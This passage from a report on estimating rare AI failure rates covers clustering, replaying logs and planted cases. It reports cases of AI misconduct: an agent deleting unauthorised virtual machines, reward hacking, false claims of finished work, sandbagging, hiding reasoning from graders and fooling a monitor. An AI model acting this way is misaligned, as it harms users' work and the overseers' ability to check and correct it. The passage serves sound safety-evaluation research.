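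Volunteered logs are still a good test of the lightweight classifier. If it gave low scores to several of these 19 people's worst conversations, its low-scoring group would probably contain similar cases. High scores for all of them would be less informative, because people may never volunteer the kinds of case that the classifier misses.

### Finding patterns by clustering

A classifier can only score conversations for a behaviour somebody has thought of. To look for others, a team can group similar conversations and examine the groups. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built for this.

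Clio has a language model answer a question about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, in a sentence or two. Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, uses these numbers to group the answers into clusters. A language model then names and describes each cluster and arranges the clusters into a hierarchy. Analysts normally see the descriptions rather than the conversations. At 2024 prices, this cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations, or about $4,900 for a week of the invented service's conversations.

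Clustering can reveal problems that no single conversation shows. In one case, Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but an investigation found that the accounts were coordinated, and Anthropic removed them.

To protect privacy, Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. It also prompts its models to leave out private details and checks the finished descriptions for any that remain. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

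The minimum sizes can also hide the rarest patterns. If the invented service ran such a system on a tenth of its week, the sample would include about 55 affected conversations from 53 users. If the minimum were 100 accounts per cluster, for example, analysts would never see these conversations as a separate cluster. A run on the whole week would include all 400 affected users, but their conversations could still be spread over many clusters. If the model reinforced delusions about physics, religion and surveillance, grouping by topic would put these conversations among thousands of harmless ones on the same subjects.

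Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum cluster sizes and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts. This removes the privacy filter, but a few unusual conversations can still be hidden in a larger cluster. Anthropic also keeps the number of clusters secret, because knowing it would help people work out how much coordinated activity could go unnoticed.

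Filtering the conversations first makes rare patterns easier to find. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had a model select conversations related to American politics, then ran Clio on those. At the invented service, clustering only the 10,000 highest-scoring conversations would raise the share of real cases from 0.0055% to 5%.

Clustering can also show where a classifier misses cases. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for clusters with high ratings that Anthropic's safety classifiers seldom flagged. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material and flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. A team measuring a rare behaviour could treat clusters like these as an intermediate group and label more conversations from them, leaving fewer cases among the millions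 of conversations with low scores.

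## Replaying logged conversations with a new model

The methods described so far measure a model that people already use. A developer would rather know how often a new model fails before releasing it, but an unreleased model has no user logs. Deployment simulation uses an earlier model's logs instead. The developer cuts each conversation off after a user message, has the new model write the next reply, and grades that reply as if a user had received it. Williams and colleagues tested the method on OpenAI's GPT-5 series, and the company has since used it to assess GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

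### From prefix to forecast

Suppose the invented service wants to replace its model. The week's logs contain 50 million user messages, and the team draws a million of them uniformly at random. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and deletes the rest, including the old model's reply. Because the team draws messages rather than conversations, the result is a rate per reply.

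The new model then answers each prefix once, with the instructions, tools and settings it would have in real use. An automated audit searches the answers for kinds of failure that the team doesn't yet track. The team writes a grader for any it finds, then freezes all its graders so that nobody can adjust them later to fit the results. For each behaviour:

forecast rate = new replies that the grader flags ÷ prefixes replayed

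The team can use these forecasts to decide whether to release the model. If it releases the model, it runs the same graders on real conversations with it to check whether each rate moved in the forecast direction and how close each forecast came. It also audits those conversations for failures missing from its list.

If the new model fails as often as the old one, in 2.2 of every 100,000 replies, the million new replies will include about 22 bad ones. A grader with a false positive rate of one in 1,000 will also wrongly flag about 1,000 good ones. Comparing the forecast with the outcome won't expose these mistakes, because the same grader labels both sets of replies. The forecast and the observed rate could both be 102 in 100,000 when the true rate was 2.2 in 100,000 both times.

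The method also covers only one reply at a time, and the earlier replies in each prefix come from the old model. A new model that would have encouraged a user's delusion from the first message may start from a conversation in which the old model has already calmed the user down. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

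### How well OpenAI's forecasts did

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. Eleven of the behaviours were kinds of disallowed or harmful content, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as the model claiming to have finished work it had not done. The researchers made 60 forecasts for the three newer models. The 40 for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, but they publicly registered those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

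The researchers compared simulation with two simpler methods. One assumes that the new model will fail exactly as often as its predecessor. The other uses OpenAI's hard prompts, which are real user prompts that made earlier models fail. For each of the nine behaviours these prompts cover, the researchers plotted three earlier models' failure rates on the prompts against their rates in traffic, using logarithmic scales. They then fitted a straight line to the three points, which are very few for a fit, and used it to convert GPT-5.4's failure rate on the prompts into a predicted rate in traffic.

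The table gives eight of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
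| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Support for extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's best result was for lying about tools, where a model misreports what a tool returned or invents a result. It forecast that the rate would triple, and it did. But the forecasts tended to be too low for disallowed or harmful content, where underestimates matter most for safety. Among the 11 kinds of such content, eight forecasts were below the observed rate and two were above it.

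Simulation predicted the direction of large changes well. Across the three releases, 13 of the rates covered by both methods changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation got the direction right for 12 of them and the hard prompts for seven. The methods disagreed on five, and simulation was right each time. For the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right eight times and the hard prompts nine times, about as often as chance. In some of those cases, such as self-harm from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the rate hardly moved.

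The forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. A high correlation is easy to get here because some of the behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, and the common ones mostly stay common from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

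The registered tests used a stricter score, the binomial negative log-likelihood. If the graders flag K of N real replies and the forecast rate is p, the score is:

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] ÷ N

A lower score is better because it means the observed count would be less surprising if the forecast were true. Simulation scored better than the previous model's rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce an average at least this favourable to simulation about two times in three (p = 0.66).

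That average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. The 2.5-fold miss on fabricated facts counted against simulation more than the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking, because fabricated facts are about nine times as common. The average would have favoured simulation if fabricated facts were excluded, and would have been much worse for it if lying about tools were excluded. The labels for fabricated facts may also be among the least reliable, since OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, published in July 2026, describes the grader for that category as having lower precision.

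Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did better where it was most needed, on behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It came closer to the new rate than the previous rate did in eight of those 11 cases, compared with three of the other nine. But nobody knows before release which rates will change. The comparison also favours simulation by construction, because it selects the behaviours for which assuming no change was least accurate.

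The evidence that simulation beats hard prompts is better, but still weak. The final comparison gave a p-value of 0.047, and nearly all the advantage came from three of the nine behaviours. One was extremism, where no earlier model had failed on the hard prompts. Another was help with non-violent crime, where GPT-5.4 had no failures on the hard prompts, so the fitted line gave a forecast of 0.7 in 100,000. The observed rate was 11.4 in 100,000.

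The p-value also changed considerably during the study. The researchers first registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes in their inputs. A coding error had made the hard prompts look worse than they were, and a copying error had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 in 100,000 instead of 267.7.

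| Version of the forecasts | Closer than the previous rate | p-value | Closer than hard prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing the outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Both mistakes had made simulation look better than it was. The researchers deserve credit for publishing all three versions. They say the final result against hard prompts should not count as confirmatory. The only forecasts they made entirely before release did not clearly beat either alternative.

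### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

In calculator hacking, a model does arithmetic in its browser tool and passes it off as a web search. This is a form of reward hacking, where a model learns behaviour that scores well in training without doing what its developers intended.

Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the observed rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a developer relying on the prediction would have expected the rate to fall to less than a sixth of that, but it more than tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

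A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, for example in its tools or settings. It can also go wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model. The researchers separated these by running a further simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own real conversations. If the environment were perfect, this would reproduce GPT-5.4's observed rates apart from sampling error. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

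forecast ÷ observed rate = (rate on old prefixes ÷ rate on new prefixes) × (rate on new prefixes ÷ observed rate)

GPT-5.4 writes the simulated replies in both the numerator and the denominator of the first ratio, and only the prefixes differ. The second ratio compares simulated and real replies to the same kind of conversation, so it isolates the effect of the environment. These two effects can offset each other. For example, if old prefixes halve the rate and the environment doubles it, the forecast will be correct only by chance.

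With a perfect environment, the largest error for any of the 20 behaviours would have been about 2.5-fold. The changed prefixes can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 of the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking, and the environment must explain at least a factor of eight. Williams and colleagues suspect that their environment errors came mainly from generating replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT users, and say they have since fixed this. They don't explain why it affected calculator hacking so badly, but a behaviour that consists of misusing a tool could easily be mismeasured if the simulated tool differs from the real one.

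The 2.5-fold limit also gives some reassurance about grading only one reply. The old prefixes contain GPT-5.2's earlier replies, while GPT-5.4's prefixes contain its own, so the first ratio includes any effect of the old model's replies. For these 20 behaviours and these two fairly similar models, the combined effect of those replies and the change in users never exceeded 2.5-fold. The effect could be much larger if the two models differed more in capability.

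Part of this check is possible before release. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI first had the old model, GPT-5.5, answer prefixes from its own logs and compared the results with its real rates. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI then compared GPT-5.6 Sol's simulated rates with GPT-5.5's simulated rates instead of its real ones. This cancels out any distortion from the environment that changes both models' rates by the same factor, but it doesn't correct for an environment that suppresses a behaviour only the new model has.

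Checking forecasts against real rates after release has been harder to keep up. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI forecast rates using a simulation based on GPT-5.4's conversations, and warned that both the traffic and its own processing change over time. By the time the GPT-5.6 card came out, the simulation software had changed so much that OpenAI could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates, so the forecasts remain untested. The company says it will prioritise such comparisons in future.

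### How few cases lie behind a low forecast

Williams and colleagues adjust their rates slightly so that a count of zero does not produce a rate of zero:

adjusted rate = (cases + ½) ÷ (replies + 1)

Working backwards from this formula gives the approximate number of cases behind each forecast. The simulations for GPT-5.4 used prefixes from about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, so a forecast of 1.3 in 100,000 comes from about two cases, and the forecast of 1.7 for calculator hacking comes from about three. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for three cases runs from 0.3 to 4.4 in 100,000, so sampling chance could explain a real rate of 4 but not one of 35.2.

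The predictions for extremism depended on so few simulated cases that one more or one fewer could have changed any of them. The forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were all 1.3 in 100,000, while the observed rates were 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6. Simulation predicted the direction of change correctly all three times, because the simulated rates for the preceding models were 0.7, 1.9 and 0.8. Those rates correspond to about one, three and one cases for the preceding models, compared with about two for each new model.

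Those three predictions are among the 12 that simulation got right. The hard prompts got all three wrong because they produced no extremist replies from any model, and the study counts a tie as a failure. On the ten predictions that weren't about extremism, simulation got nine right and the hard prompts got seven, a gap that could easily be luck.

The GPT-5.6 system card has a useful way to judge whether a gap between simulated and real rates is larger than chance would produce. It first combines the two counts into an effective count, k:

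1/k = 1/(cases in the simulation) + 1/(cases in real traffic)

If the true rates are equal, the ratio between the two measured rates should stay within a factor of e^(1.645/√k) about 90% of the time, where k is the product of the two case counts divided by their sum. With 100 cases on each side, that factor is about 1.3. With ten on each side it is about 2.1, and with two it is about 5, although the approximation is crude for counts that small. Using this test, OpenAI found that most of its simulation's errors for disallowed content were consistent with chance, but several of its errors for misaligned behaviour were not.

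In the same card, OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40% under GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that harmful responses on mental health would fall by about 40%. It also predicted that concealed uncertainty would fall by 10% and false claims of completed work by about 30%. OpenAI selected these changes using a 10% significance threshold and did not correct for the number of behaviours it tested. Twenty comparisons at that threshold could produce up to two false positives on average if nothing had changed, so one or two of these predictions may be due to chance.

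Simulating more replies would give more cases, but sample size limits this method just as it limits the use of real logs. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The limit is stricter for the automated audit, which may need several examples to recognise a new type of failure.

A developer can have the new model answer each prefix many times instead of once. This would help with a failure that occurs one time in 10 million in response to an ordinary request, but not with one that occurs every time in response to a request too rare to appear in the sample. Old logs also can't contain requests for something that users could not yet do. If the invented service's new model can send emails and the old one could not, no prefix will contain a request to send one.

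### Simulating the tools

Coding agent sessions are harder to replay than chats, which may need only the text of the conversation. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls to read files, run programs and contact other services, and each result can depend on what the agent did before. The files and services have usually changed by the time of the replay. Rebuilding them exactly may be impossible, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

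An incident from OpenAI's internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates the danger. A user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. When it could not find them, it picked three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be gone.

Williams and colleagues avoided this by having another language model, GPT-5.4, play the part of the tools. When the model under test issues a command, the tool simulator writes a plausible response. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, choosing only from sessions for which they had the complete state of the code. They gave the simulator four aids:

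- The original session, so that a command identical to one in the log gets the same result, including any error. This matters because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator can run commands that don't need outside access.
- A searchable database of tool calls and responses from other sessions.
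- Read-only access to network services, to find out what a request would probably have returned.

To test realism, they showed a model based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That result may overstate the realism somewhat. The same model both simulated the tools and judged the result, so it could have overlooked its own mistakes. When OpenAI later used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge of its own simulated sessions, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 42% of the time, which is still fairly close to guessing. More fundamentally, simulations can be realistic on average but not in the few sessions where something goes badly wrong. The original session is less helpful when the new model departs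 from what the old one did, which is where new kinds of misbehaviour are likely to appear.

The rates are more direct evidence. When GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own coding sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misaligned behaviour were, according to OpenAI, just about within the error bars of the real ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, simulation predicted more serious misbehaviour than with GPT-5.5, such as disabling monitoring or uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. OpenAI then monitored the model's real use inside the company and found increases of similar size. The method successfully predicted the direction and approximate size of the change, but not its exact size.

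OpenAI also used a simulation to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same coding tasks. Astra received about half as many serious flags, and a change in what employees asked for cannot explain the difference. But OpenAI calls the result a signal about risk inside the company rather than a direct measure of risk to outside users, who give coding agents different work. The graders also rely on the models' written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information there, so some of the drop in flags could come from misbehaviour that is harder to see.

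### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

Outside researchers can run a new model through its public interface, but they don't have the developer's logs. Williams and colleagues tested whether those logs could be replaced with WildChat, a public dataset of about a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to the models and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations, and compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

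The forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent logs. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast from WildChat would be about 4 or 24, and one from the private logs about 6 or 18. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given behaviour 63.9% of the time. That is better than guessing, but an outsider who relied on them to choose the safer model would be wrong more than a third of the time.

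Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either, although OpenAI's graders use it to detect misaligned behaviour. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for those behaviours from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. In a companion post that covers five models instead of three, Sheahan and Carroll report errors of 3.6-fold with the reasoning and 4.0-fold without it. The error increased most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. This makes sense because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

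The post also found that about 95% of WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 100 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but far too rough to detect a doubling. However, WildChat conversations elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though they predate the model by more than a year. Old conversations can therefore reveal failures specific to a new model if they contain the kind of request that triggers those failures.

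WildChat gave much worse forecasts for behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll classed six of their 19 categories as closest to agentic work, including lying about tools and false claims of completed work, and report errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6-fold across all eight categories of misaligned behaviour, which include the six agentic ones. The two figures are probably different kinds of average, and a few very large errors may account for the larger one. Forecasts for the agentic categories were also significantly worse on a separate statistical score, so the gap seems real, though its size is unclear.

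The dataset may explain this. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello. Such conversations give a model few chances to misreport a long task. People who knew that their chats would become public may also have avoided sensitive subjects, which would make WildChat poorly suited to measuring failures involving self-harm or delusions. A behaviour as rare as the one in the invented service would appear only about twice in 100,000 prefixes.

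Outsiders also can't do the method's final step, because checking a forecast requires real conversations with the new model. OpenAI could measure WildChat's errors only because it could compare WildChat with its own private logs. Those errors may not carry over to other companies' models, since everyone in WildChat was talking to an OpenAI model. Williams and colleagues ask other developers to run the same comparison on their own logs. Outsiders would then know how far to trust a forecast for each company's models.

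## Adding synthetic and deliberately hard cases

When dangerous requests are missing from the logs or too rare, a team can add its own cases by writing them, generating them with a model, or picking out real conversations that earlier models handled badly. It can use these cases to test the model, or to test or train the grader. The added cases alone can't show how often the behaviour occurs in traffic, because the team decided how many to add.

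### Testing the model on hard situations

In October 2025, OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations. The August version responded as the company wanted in 27% of them, and the updated version did so in 92%. The company ran similar tests for suicide and emotional reliance. The table compares the results with the improvements OpenAI estimated in real use.

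| Area | Failures on the hard test, August version | Failures on the hard test, updated version | Fall on the test | Estimated fall in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | About 80% |

The update clearly helped, but in two of the three areas the improvement was much larger on the test than in real use. OpenAI's choice of cases may explain part of the gap. In its addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI says it built the new tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

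Building a test from one model's failures favours later models. Suppose two models each fail in 1% of conversations with distressed users, and their failures are unrelated. On a test built from the first model's failures, the first model would fail nearly 100% of the time and the second about 1%, even though both fail equally often in real use.

The starting failure rate also depends on the test's designers, who want a test that the current model often fails. Once a model passes 97% of 1,000 cases, only 30 failures are left to study. The developer then needs a harder test, whose scores can't be compared with the old ones.

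Changing how strongly a test provokes models can change which one looks worse. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) measured how often AI agents lied when they had only an incentive to lie and when they were instructed to deceive. In one setting, with only the incentive, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied 9% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro lied 53% of the time. With instructions, the rates were 88% and 86%. A developer who ran only the instructed test would have missed the nearly sixfold difference in how often the two models lied without instructions.

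Anthropic accordingly describes the misbehaviour it provoked in staged scenarios for AI agents as early warning signs, not real-world incidents.

### From a test score to a rate in traffic

To convert test results into a traffic rate, a team has to know how common each kind of situation is:

traffic rate = sum over kinds of situation of (share of traffic × failure rate in that kind)

Suppose the model fails on 40% of the cases in a hard test about distress. Applying that rate to the invented service's 5,500 weekly conversations with distressed users gives an estimate of 2,200 failures. This is too high because the test's cases are harder than most real ones. Suppose only 500 of the 5,500 conversations are as hard as the test, and the model fails in 40% of those and 7% of the 5,000 milder ones. The true number is then 200 + 350 = 550 failures, a quarter of the estimate.

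The test supplies only the 40% failure rate. The number of hard conversations and the failure rate in milder ones must come from real logs, for example from a weighted sample. The team must also check that the test cases resemble the 500 hard conversations, and that the model doesn't fail in conversations without distress.

A large improvement on a test can have a modest effect on users. With the same numbers, if a new model cut failures on the hard test from 40% to 10% but did no better in the milder conversations, the weekly total would fall from 550 to 400. That is a 27% reduction in failures in real traffic, compared with 75% on the test.

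This shortcut would be just as unsafe with OpenAI's figures. Multiplying the 0.01% of messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania by the August model's 73% failure rate gives 7.3 failures per 100,000 messages, but this assumes that every such message is as hard as the ones in the test.

### When a model recognises the test

A test score may also mislead if the model can distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own earlier runs and had it classify each as real use or an evaluation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it misclassified came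 largely from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

The traditional tests covered scheming, reward hacking, coding, mathematics and research questions. They did not include OpenAI's hard prompts, which come from real conversations and probably look much more natural, so the 99% figure is a reason to distrust tests that look artificial, but not necessarily every test made of hard cases.

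A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed awareness of an alignment test in 27% of runs in the scheming tests, 1.2% of runs in the reward-hacking tests, and 0.018% of real traffic. Reasoning about grading or oversight in general, which OpenAI calls metagaming, was more common, appearing in 62% of the scheming runs and 76% of the reward-hacking runs, but only 0.12% of real conversations. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post by OpenAI researchers, reports a rate of about 0.03% of ChatGPT replies after people confirmed the flags, though it warns that rates for different models are not comparable.

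A team can't assume that a model always looks safer when it recognises a test. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model learned that a high score would stop its developers from deploying it. Between a late stage of training and the released version, the share of runs with metagaming rose from 24% to 55%, and the share in which the model misbehaved by deliberately doing badly rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The two increases may have separate causes.

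### Comparing rankings from real and synthetic conversations

Sheahan and Carroll found that an artificial test ranked models in almost the same order as a test using real user prompts, which suggests that artificial tests may not be badly distorted. They had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and used an OpenAI model to check whether each answer contained anything misaligned. They then compared the results with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations lasting several turns to look for serious misalignment. For the 11 models with both scores, the rank correlation was 0.97, and the two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs.

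Sheahan and Carroll offer two possible explanations. WildChat may measure a general tendency towards safe behaviour that carries over to the high-stakes situations Petri creates. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary failings, such as making things up or complying too readily, in which case both methods mostly measure general quality. They say they don't know which is correct.

The second explanation seems more likely, at least for the WildChat scores. A behaviour as rare as the invented service's would appear about once in every two samples of 10,000 answers, so common failings must determine the WildChat ranking. The two sets of scores also follow a similar trend over time, and if newer models do better on both, that alone would produce much of the agreement. Comparing WildChat with Petri's scores for one serious behaviour at a time, such as undermining oversight, would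 be more informative.

The comparison has its own weaknesses. The researchers had to infer some of the models' names in the Petri results from their release dates. Their judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured OpenAI's other models. Repeating the comparison with a different judge barely changed the order, but that judge was also an OpenAI model. Even a perfect match in rankings would not show how often any of the models fails.

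### Planting known cases to test the grader

Added cases can also show how many real cases a grader misses. The team at the invented service could mix 100 conversations known to show the behaviour into its logs, run the grader as usual and count how many of the 100 it flags. The team would then exclude these conversations from the week's count.

If the grader flags 90 of 100 planted cases, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from 82% to 95%. Dividing the team's 495 confirmed flags from real traffic by the two ends of that interval gives a total of 520 to 600 cases. Planting cases takes far less work than searching for missed ones among millions of unflagged conversations. If the team planted only 20 cases and the grader flagged 18, the interval would run from 68% to 99%.

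The interval accounts only for random error and assumes that planted cases are as hard to detect as natural ones. If the grader caught 90% of planted cases but only 45% of natural ones, the 495 flags would correspond to 1,100 real cases. Planting another 1,000 cases would narrow the interval but would not correct this error.

*NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording what AI agents do, illustrates the problem. Its scanner removed all 14 passwords and other credentials that the researchers had planted. With only 14 cases, the true recall could still be as low as 77%. More importantly, the researchers had designed the planted credentials to match the scanner's rules. They acknowledge that the test shows that the scanner removes what they built it to recognise, but not how many real credentials have other forms.

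Planting cases can also make human reviewers seem more accurate than they are in ordinary work, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening experiment in which the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. A reviewer who misses 5% of cases when they make up half of a test set might therefore miss 20% in ordinary work. To measure the reviewer's recall fairly, the team has to plant few enough cases that they remain rare.

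Planting many cases to keep reviewers alert may not help much. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to improve detection of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also produced more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, screening with extra planted cases was no more sensitive than having two people screen each image.

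### Natural cases are often harder to detect

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, built a dataset called MALT to check its own monitors. It contains 10,919 transcripts of AI agents, including 103 in which an agent cheated on a task without being told to. It also has 1,505 in which METR told the model to misbehave, mainly by secretly underperforming.

The prompted models often wrote that they had instructions to sabotage the task, so METR tried to make these cases more realistic by having another model remove such remarks. METR edited every transcript with visible reasoning in the same way, so that signs of editing would not reveal which ones came from prompted models. Even so, METR says the prompted cases are often obvious.

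With the false positive rate fixed at 5%, METR's best monitors caught 87% of the cheating, which occurred naturally, and 78% of the underperformance, which was prompted. The difference may be due to the behaviours themselves, since cheating usually shows in an agent's code, whereas deliberate underperformance may show only in its reasoning. MALT can't show whether natural and prompted cases of the same behaviour are equally easy to catch, because METR looked for natural underperformance and found no serious examples.

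The natural cases may not be typical either, because METR found them partly through keywords and suspicious scores. Its monitors also missed some blatant cases. One agent slowed the scoring program's clock by a factor of 1,000 to make its own code seem faster, and the monitor gave this a suspicion score of zero.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison. It tests lie detectors that read a model's internal activity, using deceptive replies to the same kinds of scenario, some from models told to deceive and others from models given no such instruction. The detectors separated the instructed lies from truthful replies almost perfectly, but flagged only 9% of the spontaneous lies by an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those by a 70-billion-parameter one.

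The overall results did not show this failure because only 4% of the larger model's lies in the test were spontaneous. A detector that caught every instructed lie and 2% of the spontaneous ones would have a recall of 96% on that mix. In real use, where nobody tells the model to lie, the detector's recall would be 2%.

Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the detectors are broken. Many of the missed lies worked by omission, euphemism or selective emphasis. Some replies labelled deceptive disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful version, and may not have been lies at all. The 2% figure therefore understates the detector's performance, but a team measuring natural deception would face the same ambiguous cases.

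Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tried to remove this doubt by training models to hold a secret and deny it, then checking that the models' reasoning showed they knew the truth. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared these trained lies with prompted ones. Accuracy counted lies and honest replies equally, so guessing would give 50%. Three detectors that did not read the reasoning had a median accuracy of 81% to 85% on prompted lies, but only 50% to 65% on trained ones.

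Training does not explain the whole drop. When the researchers prompted models to keep one of the same secrets, two of the three detectors also did badly, so the kind of lie, rather than the training, was probably the problem. A fourth detector, which read the models' reasoning, reached 82% on the trained lies, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

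The gap also appears outside lie detection. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tested a detector for malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads. It caught 86.2% of original attacks, 97.0% of transformed ones and 99.9% of those labelled synthetic. It missed about one original attack in seven, but only about one synthetic attack in 800. The overall recall of 94.8% depended on how many of each kind the test contained. The result for transformed attacks suggests that even altering real attacks can make them easier to catch.

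Recall can vary just as much between datasets that differ in more than the origin of their cases. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as detectors of reward hacking on six datasets. For the four strongest models with complete results, recall was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on MALT and TRACE, two sets of long transcripts with tool use, than on the other four datasets. The datasets differed in length, task and how the researchers obtained the cases, so the cause is unclear. But a team that had measured recall on the easier datasets would have greatly overestimated it on the agent transcripts.

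Natural cases, such as those Dobi and colleagues use at Pinterest, are a better check than planted ones when a team can find enough of them. A uniform sample at the invented service would contain too few. The team could instead use the 500 cases among its highest-scoring conversations, but a classifier has already scored these as suspicious. The team could sensibly treat recall on either planted or high-scoring cases as a probable upper limit, which makes the corrected rate a probable lower limit.

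### Training a grader on enriched data

A classifier trained on ordinary traffic could be right 99.99% of the time by never flagging anything. Teams therefore often train on a mixture in which half the examples are real cases of the behaviour. The classifier learns what the behaviour looks like, but its scores are then calibrated for traffic in which half of all conversations show it.

The team can correct the scores by using odds. A probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and:

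odds in traffic = odds from the score × (odds of a case in traffic ÷ odds of a case in training)

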